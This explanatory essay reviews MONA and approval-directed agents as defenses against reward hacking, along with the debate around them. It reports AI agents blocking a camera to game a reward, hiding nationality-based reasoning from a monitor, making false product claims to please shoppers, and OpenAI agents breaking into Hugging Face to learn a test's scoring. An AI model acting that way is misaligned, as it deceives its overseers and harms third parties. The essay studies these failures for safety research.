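Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA worked only because its agent never came across the trick. They started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the trick and learned to deliver one box, in about as many steps as a new network needed. They show the best of three runs and say the other two were similar. This is some of their clearest evidence for the theorem, because training removed a trick the agent already knew.

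### Attempts to repeat and extend the results

Farquhar and colleagues published MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. A brief search found one attempt to reproduce it, a preprint by Heath, an independent researcher, that covers only the grid. Heath reran the version that calculates the best actions, but the neural-network figures above come from the original team's files. They confirm what the team measured but don't show that new training runs would give the same result. Heath's own runs, which replace the perfect overseer with a learned one, were far shorter and mostly used a single seed.

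The language-model experiments are harder to repeat because Farquhar and colleagues can't share the full RL procedure, parts of which are proprietary, though they describe their prompts, rewards and data in detail. Both experiments last only two steps, so they can't show whether MONA keeps a model useful over hundreds of steps. Farquhar and colleagues say they tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but found it very hard to get any multi-step RL to work on language models. They expected this to have become easier by 2025, but most of the team had moved on to other work.

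Another environment, a series of auctions between two agents, produced no clear result. Each agent had a private limit, and the winner kept the difference between its limit and the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The ordinary RL agents tried to collude, sometimes by signaling a high limit with an opening bid of 0.0001 and a low one with 0.01, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as MONA's agents did. The researchers attribute this to the training setup. Since ordinary RL never settled on a hack, the experiment couldn't test whether MONA would prevent one.

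### Looking a few steps ahead

A designer can also choose something between MONA and ordinary RL. In the M-step version, the agent trains on the immediate rewards for the next M steps, plus the overseer's approval of the situation after those steps. If M is 3, Arthur's action on Monday gets credit for the rewards on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and Hugh's judgment covers the rest of the week. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the episode gives ordinary RL.

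A discount factor also shortens an agent's outlook, but more gradually. With γ at 0.5, Friday's reward still has a weight of 0.0625 in Monday's decision, which could be enough to justify a trick if the reward is large. Setting M to 3 instead gives Friday's reward no direct weight.

Friday's reward can still affect Monday's action indirectly. Wednesday's action gets credit for Friday's reward, because Friday is within three days of Wednesday, so Friday's reward shapes what Arthur does on Wednesday. That affects Wednesday's reward, which Monday's action gets credit for. Farquhar and colleagues say the results are hard to predict but are probably less dangerous than optimizing for Friday directly. This indirect effect disappears only when M is 1.

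On the grid, a longer horizon made camera-blocking more common. It also helped the agent complete the task when approval was missing or unreliable, because the agent could then plan for the reward for reaching the hole directly. A designer would therefore want to know how many steps the simplest hack takes. The researchers made the hack harder by using four semi-transparent boxes and varying whether it took one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes the agent needed, the further ahead it could safely look. In real tasks nobody knows how long the shortest hack is, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess.

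A shorter horizon is not always safer, nor a longer one always more capable. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path because it sees a reward there, and ends up with −91. An agent could also complete a hack longer than its horizon if the first steps happened to score well for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for hacks, since it requires luck.

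### How much to put in one step

MONA's protection depends on how much a single step includes. If Arthur's step is one email, Hugh can read it. If the step is "handle my correspondence for a month", Arthur can carry out the whole folder trick within that step, and MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. The same problem arose with the berry farm.

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. A weak agent might be allowed long steps, but a strongly superhuman one might need very short steps, and Farquhar and colleagues can't say how short.

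Farquhar and colleagues favor small steps because they assume that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. Lindner told Filan that ten steps give a model many more ways to trick its overseer than one step does. A long sequence may also take the agent into situations so unfamiliar that people trust the numerical score instead of their own understanding. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacks to produce mostly useless behavior. That seems reasonable for an email or a short function, but an action that launches a long program could do as much damage as many small ones.

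Very small steps also have drawbacks. One reader asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, and whether it would learn actions that looked good but accomplished nothing. One of the developers replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" by mistake. At the next step, the overseer would see the wrong page and approve of going back, and then of clicking "Book". The agent would waste some clicks but still get the table. He suggested that if each action was only a click, a designer should group perhaps a hundred clicks into one step.

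### Compared with Christiano's rule

One of MONA's developers says the idea reached the team through Christiano or his blog posts. Christiano's Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings each time it chooses an action, while MONA uses ratings during training to adjust a policy. After training, the policy produces an action directly, without necessarily predicting how anyone would rate it.

This makes MONA much easier to build with existing methods. A language model can't list every possible reply to an email and rate them all, but RL can make well-rated replies more likely. The designer doesn't need a separate approval predictor, although one may be useful if people can't rate every training example. MONA can also include rewards that don't come from an overseer's judgment, such as whether code runs. Under Christiano's rule, these matter only to the extent that Hugh would consider them.

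The ratings in the language-model experiments also took much less work than the considered judgments Christiano had in mind, since each came from one quick assessment by a language model. MONA could use more careful ratings, because training can wait for ratings that would take too long to get while an agent is acting. The MONA paper mentions whole research projects as a possible source.

MONA is less flexible than the original design. If Hugh changes his mind about how Arthur should handle invitations, an approval-directed Arthur can change its behavior as soon as its predictions reflect this. A policy trained with MONA keeps the habits it learned from earlier ratings until someone retrains it, unless it has also learned to follow new instructions. Likewise, it turns itself off if it learned to do so in training in situations like the present one.

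## May the overseer look at outcomes, and what ability is lost if not?

Suppose Arthur emails one of Hugh's clients to propose a new price. If Hugh rates the email immediately, he may mark down an unusual email that would have won the contract. He could instead wait a week to see how the client responds, but then he may give a high rating to an email that won the contract by misstating the terms, because he sees only that the client signed.

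Ngo used the example of an agent sending an email to show why an overseer might need to wait for outcomes. In ordinary RL, an overseer who can't tell whether the email is good can give it a reward of 0, then reward the agent later, when the reply makes things clearer. Training then credits the email for the later reward. Under myopic optimization, later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions, so the overseer has to judge the email straight away. Ngo considers this a serious handicap, because the overseer has to predict every mechanism that the agent should learn to use.

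Shah replied that the overseer doesn't have to rate actions immediately. Most deep RL algorithms don't use the rewards until an episode is over, so the overseer could watch the whole episode and then rate each action separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia". Training still scores each action only on its own rating, but the overseer takes account of what happened afterwards when giving that rating.

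Ngo agreed that semi-myopia would recover some of the lost ability, but he thought it would also make the overseer easier to manipulate. Suppose Arthur's first ten actions together deceive Hugh into thinking the result is wonderful. If Hugh looks at the result before he rates anything, he'll rate all ten actions highly, and training will reinforce them all, much as ordinary RL would. Shah accepted that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps should rate the actions before that many steps have passed. Hugh might therefore wait for the client's first reply before rating, but not for the contract.

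### Six ways to form approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to form approval, which depend more and more on outcomes and become roughly less safe. In the earlier folder example, Arthur hides the difficult messages on Monday so that Friday's report scores well. Hugh could rate Monday's action in any of these ways:

1. **Hugh predicts how he would finish the week himself.** He would report on every message, so he sees no benefit in the folder. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive, because Hugh approves only of steps in plans that he could carry out.
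2. **Hugh predicts how useful the action will be if Arthur carries on.** He doesn't see what Arthur goes on to do. He can now approve of plans that he couldn't carry out, as long as he understands why they would help. Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of approval in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
3. **Hugh asks a better forecaster.** He might open a prediction market, where traders bet on Friday's score, or commission a research team. Arthur can then use any plan that the forecaster understands. But a trader who spots the folder trick will bet on a high score without telling Hugh why, and Hugh will approve of the trick without knowing it.
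4. **Hugh finishes the week himself in an accurate simulator and uses the score he gets.** This blocks tricks that Hugh would almost never complete. But he may open the inbox on Friday, report on what he finds there, and complete the folder trick by accident. Arthur gains by nudging him towards such mistakes.
5. **Arthur finishes the week in the simulator.** If the simulator is perfect, Arthur has much the same incentives as under ordinary RL. The only tricks this rules out are those that depend on something missing from the simulator.
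6. **Hugh lets the real week play out and gives Monday's action credit for the later rewards.** This is ordinary RL under another name, so the folder trick pays in full.

Outcomes can also affect a rating when Hugh relies on his own forecast. Filan pointed out in his interview with Lindner that the danger depends on how much the overseer can foresee. Hugh has no reason to approve of a trick if he doesn't realize it will raise the score, and he disapproves if he sees both the high score and the trick behind it. He wrongly approves when he foresees the good result but not the bad means. For example, he might foresee that a company structure Arthur proposes will be profitable, without noticing that the profits will come from something shady.

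Lindner agreed that in such a case Hugh's present rating includes the later reward. Lindner thought Hugh was more likely to foresee too little or to understand the whole plan than to end up in between, but he accepted that a prediction market could produce the dangerous combination. He said the team had no general method for designing approval that avoids it.

### A frozen model makes the decision

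Letting a model finish the task is useful in practice because developers can then score every step automatically. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task, where the agent summarizes an application and then decides from the summary alone. In the main experiment, a language model rated the summary. In this test, a frozen model instead made the decision from the summary, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time.

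This arrangement gives the agent no reason to develop a code for its later self to read, because the agent's own decision doesn't affect the summary's reward. But the agent can still learn what sways the frozen model, and it quickly learned to vary the tone of its summaries with the applicant's nationality. The frozen model's decisions then depended on nationality too. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agent's score fell, whereas the same swap had caused no fall with the language-model rater.

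The two versions differed only in where approval came from, so the experiment is good evidence that myopic optimization can't protect against approval based on outcomes. But the experiment covered only one task, and the frozen model was easy to influence, since a slanted summary can sway almost any reader.

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to compare the six methods in a realistic setting. Heath began comparing the methods on the grid with the camera and the boxes, but didn't test approval from simulated outcomes. He trained two simple classifiers on recorded episodes, one to predict the probability of intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

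In Heath's best run with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from them.

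### The case for hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as MONA, argues for showing outcomes to raters. Someone who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a shopping assistant for making customers optimistic, whether or not they end up with a good product.

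Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates what happens next before anyone gives feedback. In the main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing between three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The training data come from the following procedure:

1. A language model plays the shopper, talks to the chatbot, and buys one of the products or none.
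2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts events, simulates what the shopper discovers after the purchase.
3. The simulated shopper compares two such experiences and chooses the better one.
4. A standard training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that the shopper preferred.

In the comparison method, the shopper chooses before learning the outcome. The designers can leave the chatbot's messages out of the world model's instructions, so the chatbot can't use them to make the world model's predictions too optimistic. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot has no incentive to cause them.

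Liang and colleagues trained two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used the larger Llama-3.1-70B as both shopper and world model. For each task they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept another 1,200 examples for testing. They measured how good each purchase really was as follows:

- buying nothing scores 0;
- buying a product without the feature the shopper needs scores −1;
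- buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A shopper who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 for one, when another suitable model costs $800, therefore scores 0.8.

When Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback, the shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When it trained with hindsight, both rose, and true value ended above zero, even when the shopper received only limited information about the outcome. In one example where none of the televisions had 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

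Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern when the chatbot recommended restaurants or university courses. The models trained with hindsight on shopping alone also did better on three general benchmarks covering problems such as false statements and flattery. In a separate study with real people, RLHS improved both their choices and their satisfaction. However, the training feedback came from simulated shoppers, who may be easier or harder to mislead than people.

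Farquhar and colleagues would count a false claim about a television as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent. For future superhuman systems, they think it would be safer to keep basing ratings on foresight and to address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools.

The shopping and loan results are compatible. In both tasks, the agent influences a decision that another model makes, and training rewards it according to how that decision turns out. In the shop, the outcome shows whether the shopper got what they needed, so the agent is rewarded for persuading them only if the purchase is good. In the loan task, the score favors using nationality, which the designers want to prevent. Hindsight therefore helps when the outcome Hugh sees reflects what he cares about. For example, he would learn about the false terms in Arthur's email from the client's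 complaint a year later, but not from a signed contract.

### The ceiling on ability

If Hugh never looks at outcomes, Arthur can't learn a plan whose value only the outcome would reveal. This is because, as Christiano says, Arthur's decisions can be no better than Hugh's judgment. In the original post on Arbital, he says that if Arthur turns out to be cleverer than Hugh expected, Arthur won't use the extra intelligence when making plans. He calls this a serious problem, but one that people can fix by trial and error.

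Christiano also included "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources the imagined Hugh could use when rating an action. Hindsight would raise the limit on the agent's ability, but the loan experiment suggests that it can also bring back the incentive to hack. Whether it does depends on how Hugh gets the hindsight.

Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find a move like AlphaGo's 37th against Lee Sedol difficult or impossible to learn, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts. AlphaGo could learn from the simple signal of whether it won. Ngo estimates that its development would have taken years or decades longer if people had needed to understand the advantages of each move before training it to that level.

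Filan, who follows computer Go closely, isn't sure that this move is a good example. Lee Sedol was away from the table when AlphaGo played it, and when he returned he thought hard about it rather than dismissing it as a blunder. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to start understanding it once they saw it. Filan thinks some of the new opening moves that AI programs discovered are a better example, because they look wrong until someone plays out about ten more moves. An overseer might still learn to approve of them if they could look ten moves ahead, which is a small part of a typical game of about 200 moves.

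Lindner's main answer to the problem is that people can evaluate ideas better than they can devise them. He often reads a student's research proposal and recognizes a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself. If the quality of ideas is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten ideas averages about 0.91, and the best of a thousand averages about 0.999. Hugh can therefore gain from an agent that proposes a thousand ideas when he could think of only ten, if he can recognize the best one.

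Another way to get more from a limited overseer is to have them rate many small steps, as Christiano suggests. Ngo gives an example where this could fail. Suppose Arthur is building a rocket and makes a particular type of bolt months before the rocket needs it. To rate that step properly, Hugh has to know that the finished design will need that bolt. A small step is easier to inspect than a large one, but Hugh may still have to understand the whole plan to judge the step's value.

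Shah's answer is to make the overseer more capable than the agent. In iterated amplification, AI assistants help a person judge. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the judge and one debater together oversee the other debater. The agent never surpasses this combined overseer, which could itself surpass any person. Developers would still want the agent because it is faster than its overseer. Ngo also imagined an overseer more intelligent than the agent, but he expected that a debate about which action to take would benefit greatly if the judge could refer to later outcomes.

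MONA's experiments provide only limited support for these answers. The programming agent improved under a grader no more capable than itself, but it was instructed to program badly, so it may have been recovering a skill it already had. In the grid experiment, the overseer had perfect foresight, so there was nothing for the agent to discover.

Lindner told Filan in 2025 that researchers would need a more realistic setting to study how much the method reduces performance. Filan proposed training a Go program on approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far it could outplay that program. Lindner liked the idea. He expects agents trained this way to become significantly better than humans at some tasks if the approval is good enough, though perhaps not as good as ordinary RL could make them with a perfect reward.

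### When the cost is worth paying

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that current systems probably didn't need MONA, because agents were still weak, people used them in relatively low-stakes ways, and developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. Lindner told Filan that training one step at a time saves some computation and sometimes helps an agent find good first steps sooner, but he agreed that the cost of carefully rating every step probably outweighs the savings in computation.

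Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Based on their loan experiment, they also warned that, with the systems of the time, developers shouldn't use ordinary RL over the whole episode with a monitor's score in the reward unless they were willing to accept hidden reasoning.

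By 2026 it was harder to argue that agents were weak and the stakes low. In August of that year METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how a test's scoring worked. MONA was designed with this kind of behavior in mind. A break-in achieves nothing useful by itself, but it could help an agent score higher later. An overseer who rated each step separately would have had little reason to approve of attacking another company.

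The incident doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the break-in. It took place during a test, so we can't tell from it whether training had rewarded similar behavior. An agent could also have reasons other than later rewards to investigate how people score it. But the incident weakens the argument for relying on detection, because finding a break-in afterwards doesn't undo the harm to the company.

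Developers already train chatbots one reply at a time, which Lindner describes as "kind of MONA already". Whether the overseer may look at outcomes matters more for agents that work for hours or days. He suggests that a developer could have an agent work on a research task for an hour and then ask the overseer whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

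Keeping outcomes from the overseer seems most worthwhile when the final score is easy to game and a person can judge an hour's work. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, the developer would give up moves like AlphaGo's move 37 and gain little safety.

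## What happens when predicted approval is wrong?

Hugh may be an excellent judge and still have an assistant that misbehaves, because Arthur acts on a prediction of his rating. Suppose Hugh would rate a blunt reply to a client at 0.2, but Arthur's approval predictor gives it 0.9. Arthur sends the reply. In the original post on Arbital, Christiano argues that approval-direction tends to "fail gracefully" when something like this happens. Critics answer that an agent that always takes the top-rated action will tend to find the actions its predictor is most wrong about. (Hugh can also give a mistaken rating that Arthur predicts correctly, which is a separate problem.)

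### Why a mistake might do little harm

Christiano's first premise is that careless ratings produce a careless agent. He imagines an apathetic overseer, Hugh, who judges actions only superficially. If Hugh gives 0.8 to anything polite, the agent, Arthur, will send polite replies that don't answer the question. Arthur won't aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, because Hugh's carelessness doesn't favor any particular outcome. This is plausible as long as most replies that look fine are fine. But a polite reply that reveals a client's confidential figures would also get 0.8, so Arthur would have no reason to avoid it.

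Christiano also assumes that even a crude model of people will predict approval correctly in extreme cases. A fairly weak reasoner could learn that the overseer, Hugh, tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. In another of his essays on Arbital, Christiano uses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, in which an AI considers taking the user's brain apart to learn everything it contains. Christiano remarks that it doesn't take great intelligence to see that the user won't approve.

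The argument also assumes that Arthur has no reason to hide its mistakes. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who noticed it would change the goal. Arthur gains nothing by hiding its blunt replies, so clients complain and Hugh finds out. Christiano makes an exception for cases where the overseer approves of actions that conceal the problem.

Finally, the corrections have to move the agent toward the right behavior. Christiano compares the right behavior to the center of a huge crater of behavior that is good enough. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating him, and these habits will eventually bring it to the center, so the designer only has to make its initial behavior good enough.

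One critic argued that Arthur, the agent, has to learn both what Hugh, the overseer, is like now and what it means for him to consider an action "at length", so approval isn't obviously easier to get right than a goal. A defender replied that the predictor only has to reproduce the ratings Hugh would reach, and that doing this poorly would make Arthur less useful rather than dangerous.

A more worrying case is a predictor that models the wrong overseer. Suppose it predicts the ratings of another intelligent judge, with his own aims, instead of those of Hugh, the intended overseer. That judge would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would fix the error and the judge would lose his influence. The mistake would then stay hidden, contrary to the premise that people will notice it. Christiano thinks a failed attempt to specify Hugh is very unlikely to specify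 an equally capable mind, and will probably just produce a useless agent. He is less sure about predictors that learn from examples. For instance, the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that imitates them in order to influence the agent, Arthur, later. Christiano calls most of these exceptions obscure.

### Small errors in approval and in goals

Shah makes the narrower claim that small errors in approval are less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in a reward. In his example of the boat that drove in circles, the researchers made the fairly small mistake of using the game's score as the reward, but the best strategy under that score had nothing to do with racing.

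Suppose every predicted rating is within 0.05 of the rating Hugh would give. Hugh would then rate Arthur's choice at most 0.1 below the best action, because the predictor can underrate the best action by at most 0.05 and overrate the chosen one by at most 0.05. Now suppose an ordinary RL agent adds up rewards over 100 steps, and the reward is wrong by 0.05 at each step. The agent can gain 5 points by reaching and staying in situations where the error is in its favor. Arthur's losses can also add up over 100 decisions, but it has no incentive to seek out situations where its predictor rates actions too highly.

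The calculation depends on the word "every". Richard Ngo objected that an error can look small either because it affects few situations or because it comes from one small flaw in how the overseer arrives at ratings. He thought the second is what matters, since one false belief of Hugh's could distort thousands of ratings. He also thought the number of affected situations was a poor measure of an error's size, because it depends on how one divides up the problem.

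In the same discussion, Abram Demski proposed using Shah's claim to test whether a training method counts as "myopic". A method would pass if the errors in the overseer's answers were independent noise, but not if a wrong conclusion about human values spread from one answer to many others. An error that spread this way would be as bad as an error in an ordinary reward.

Experiments give some support to the part of Shah's claim about rewards. Heath cites work by Pan and colleagues in which small errors in specifying a reward led to qualitatively different behavior. The part about approval rests mostly on argument, and it is harder to defend when there are many actions to choose from.

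### Taking the maximum selects for errors

Suppose Arthur has several equally good actions to choose from. Its predictor makes an independent error on each one, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Arthur picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Since the actions are equally good, this is the one with the largest positive error.

The second column below shows how much the predictor overrates the winner on average. The last column shows the same calculation on Hugh's rating scale, assuming he would rate every reply 0.5 and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1.

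| Number of actions | Average error of the winner, in standard deviations | Average predicted rating of the winner, if all deserve 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.99 |

Overrating a reply does no harm if all the replies are equally good. But suppose there is also one good reply, which deserves a rating of 0.8 and which the predictor rates at about that. Arthur will usually choose it over 10 mediocre replies. With 1,000 mediocre replies, Arthur will more often than not choose one that the predictor has overrated, and with a million it will almost always do so. Considering more options makes Arthur worse at this task, even though its predictor is as accurate as before.

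That example understates how well Arthur does, because a wider search normally finds more good replies too. If the real quality of actions follows a bell curve and varies as much as the errors do, about half of the apparent lead of the top-rated action is real. With 1,000 actions, the top-rated one looks 4.6 standard deviations better than average and is really 2.3 better. A perfect predictor would have found one 3.2 better. Arthur still does much better than it would by choosing at random, and the wrong predictions only reduce its performance. This is close to what Christiano means by failing gracefully.

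The result is different if a few errors are enormous. Suppose one in every 100,000 possible actions is harmful but the predictor gives it a perfect score of 1. If Arthur considers 10 actions, the chance that they include such an action is 0.01%. With 1,000 actions the chance is 1%, and with a million it is over 99.99%. Testing the predictor on a few thousand ordinary actions would probably not reveal these errors.

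Heath cites Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure fails once people optimize it. Two of their categories match these cases. "Regressional" failure comes from ordinary noise, as with the equally good actions. "Extremal" failure happens when the measure stops tracking its target at extreme values. Shah's argument holds fairly well under regressional failure, but extremal failure violates the assumption that every prediction is roughly right.

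A real agent could consider a very large number of actions. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* estimates that a person on an ordinary day considers several plans per second, or millions per year, and that useful AI labor would require billions or trillions of evaluations. Most would be part of small decisions with few options each, so Arthur wouldn't be choosing the best of a trillion options, but even a very rare error would come up many times.

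### Predictions about unfamiliar actions

Whether enormous errors exist depends on how the predictor generalizes beyond the actions it has learned from. Yudkowsky's objection, as Christiano reports it, is that a predictor of humans might learn a rule such as "people approve of actions that maximize expected utility". To apply the rule, the predictor needs a model of what people value, how likely events are, and how to make decisions. That model might match Hugh's ratings on ordinary email and still differ from Hugh's own views. When Arthur considers something drastic, the predictor could then give its highest rating to killing the user, because that is the best action according to the model.

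Christiano was not persuaded by the example of an agent predicting that Hugh, its overseer, would approve of his own death. The prediction is wrong, and to a person it looks absurd. For Christiano, the question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice that such a prediction is wrong, or at least uncertain. He conceded that the error might look so obvious to us partly because we are humans predicting other humans.

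Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, described a related danger while setting out an argument she didn't fully accept. She said that very accurate predictors of human plans would be safe, but moderately accurate ones might not be. A system could be excellent at planning but mediocre at working out people's goals. It would predict people's plans well during training, then occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong goal. The reply was that any systematic mistake of this kind also makes predictions worse, so a few examples that expose it should lead the system to a better model. This correction works if the examples turn up before the mistake matters.

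Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether they would. Christiano wants to turn as many of these difficulties as possible into ordinary learning problems. If a user says "paint all the cars pink", Arthur should treat this as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. The number of pink cars is only one of the user's considerations, and he would reject a plan with huge side effects. Christiano regards the difficulty of learning these considerations as an empirical question.

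Yudkowsky worried mainly that nobody could settle the question in time. If a simple system learned the concept perfectly, he might object that the test problems were too similar to the training problems. If it failed, Christiano might expect a better predictor to fix the failure. Neither result would show how a much more intelligent system would handle situations that no test had covered.

Hugh also can't rate plans he doesn't understand. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that means nothing to its supervisor. A good predictor would predict that Hugh would ask for an explanation or refuse. A worse one might have learned that Hugh usually approves of Arthur's technical suggestions, and so predict a high rating. One reader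 of the post suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated human could follow, since it must have built the new concept out of simpler ones.

### Looking for inputs that fool the evaluator

An early argument for approval-direction was that nobody selects Arthur's policy to maximize a signal. Engineers train a predictor on examples, and Arthur does what it recommends. As the predictor gets worse, Arthur's behavior should drift from what Hugh wants without turning against him, because only a very specific kind of policy seeks power and ordinary prediction errors are unlikely to produce one.

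Alex Turner later argued that approval-directed agents are especially vulnerable to errors in predicted approval. He uses the term "grader-optimizer" for an agent whose main aim is to get a high output from some evaluator. In one of his examples, one agent wants diamonds, and another wants a high score from a program that grades plans by how many diamonds they would produce. The agent that wants a high score has a reason to study the program's code and find a plan that makes it malfunction. The agent that wants diamonds might come across a plan that misleads its own judgment, but it wouldn't look for one. Turner counts approval-directed agents as grader-optimizers, with the approval predictor as the evaluator.

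Shah replied that every planner relies on some evaluator. The agent that seeks diamonds still picks the plan it predicts will yield the most diamonds, so prediction errors can mislead it too. Both designs need a way to detect plans that would trick the evaluator. If the grading program examines the whole plan and gives low scores to plans that would lead to it being tricked or replaced, the second agent might also be safe.

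Shah also asked how anyone would give an agent the right values. A child whose parents want him to value hard work might value difficulty instead, and enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Turner answered that the agents' histories would differ. An agent that had earned rewards by raising a grader's output would have learned tricks for doing so, and would readily think of more. Shah accepted that history matters, but didn't see how it changed the conclusion. Near the end of the exchange, Turner guessed that they both thought it would be very hard to build a grader that is safe to optimize against, and that they mainly disagreed about how much easier the alternative would be.

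Arthur's risk of choosing an action that the predictor overrates depends largely on how the candidate actions are generated. If Arthur writes four sensible replies to an email and sends the one with the highest predicted rating, it is unlikely to have written one that the predictor badly overrates. If it starts from one reply and makes thousands of small edits, keeping each edit that raises the predicted rating, the search favors replies that the predictor overrates as well as good replies. Turner's objection is much stronger against this second procedure. Reinforcement learning resembles it, because training repeatedly changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score.

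Christiano proposes making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed, which would rule out such a search if it worked. But the predictor would first need to be able to judge those steps reliably.

### Evidence from learned evaluators

Experiments with reward models show that optimization can exploit an evaluator's errors. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this by training policies against a learned reward model and scoring the results with a separate "gold-standard" reward. As Heath summarizes the results, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell as they optimized harder against the learned model. Both scores rise early in training, but later the policy changes mainly in ways that raise only the learned model's score.

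Looking one step ahead doesn't prevent this. Chatbot developers usually score one reply at a time, and a single reply can exploit a flaw in the model that scores it. Farquhar and colleagues say the overseer's approval in MONA can come from a learned model, similar to a reward model. Exploiting a flaw in that model would be a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent. The tampering detector in the 2020 block experiments failed in a similar way, although it had caught every case in an earlier test.

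In the 2025 shopping experiments, simulated customers grew more satisfied while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. The curves look alike, but in this case the customers' own ratings were mistaken, so a perfect approval predictor wouldn't have helped.

Farquhar and colleagues tested inaccurate approval more directly on the grid with the camera, by adding varying amounts of random noise to the perfect approval. The agent that looked only one step ahead did what the designers wanted more consistently when the noise was weak. With stronger noise, the agent had to look further ahead to do well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent performed well and didn't block the camera.

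This supports Christiano's claim for one kind of error. Random noise made the one-step agent less competent but didn't lead it to cheat. However, the agent has only a few moves to choose from at each step, so picking the highest-rated one has little chance of selecting a large error. Random noise also doesn't favor the camera trick, whereas a learned predictor might overrate exactly the moves that lead to it. A longer horizon helps with noisy approval, but it also restores some of the incentive to cheat that MONA removes.

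Heath's pilot on the same grid used learned approval instead. He varied how many examples his classifiers learned from (512 or 2,048), how he adjusted their probabilities to match observed frequencies, how long he trained the agent, and whether it looked one step ahead or four. None of the learned predictors brought back frequent hacking. The agent's most common failure was not finishing the task.

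Too little training could explain why the agent in the best run never hacked but did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. An episode can last 50 moves, so the run's 1,536 steps amount to about 30 full-length episodes, compared with about 20,000 in the original experiments. An agent with so little practice rarely pushes one box into the hole, let alone blocks the camera and pushes in two. The average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets for using all 50 moves without pushing a box into the hole.

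The classifiers' weakness is another possible explanation. Running the same setup for a million steps would help separate these explanations. If the agent learned the task and still didn't hack, that would be real evidence for learned approval. If it hacked, it would have found errors in the classifiers. If it still failed at the task, the classifiers were probably too weak. Heath could also train an ordinary RL agent for 1,536 steps as a comparison. His 91.5% hacking rate for ordinary RL comes from the original full-length runs, and an ordinary agent might not have learned to hack in 30 episodes either.

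### Asking when unsure

Christiano expects simple misunderstandings to leave Arthur inert, and he relies on consultation to prevent deeper ones. If Hugh approves of being consulted whenever Arthur might have misunderstood him, Arthur will ask. Christiano also advises Hugh to insist on this sometimes even when Arthur is right, which gives the predictor examples in which asking gets the top rating.

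Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so if asking Hugh gets 0.7, Arthur will instead take a harmful action that the predictor wrongly gives 0.95. If asking gets a 1, the top of the scale, a mistaken prediction can at most tie with it. But if asking always got a 1, Arthur would ask about everything, so Hugh has to reserve that rating for high-stakes situations, and the predictor has to recognize them.

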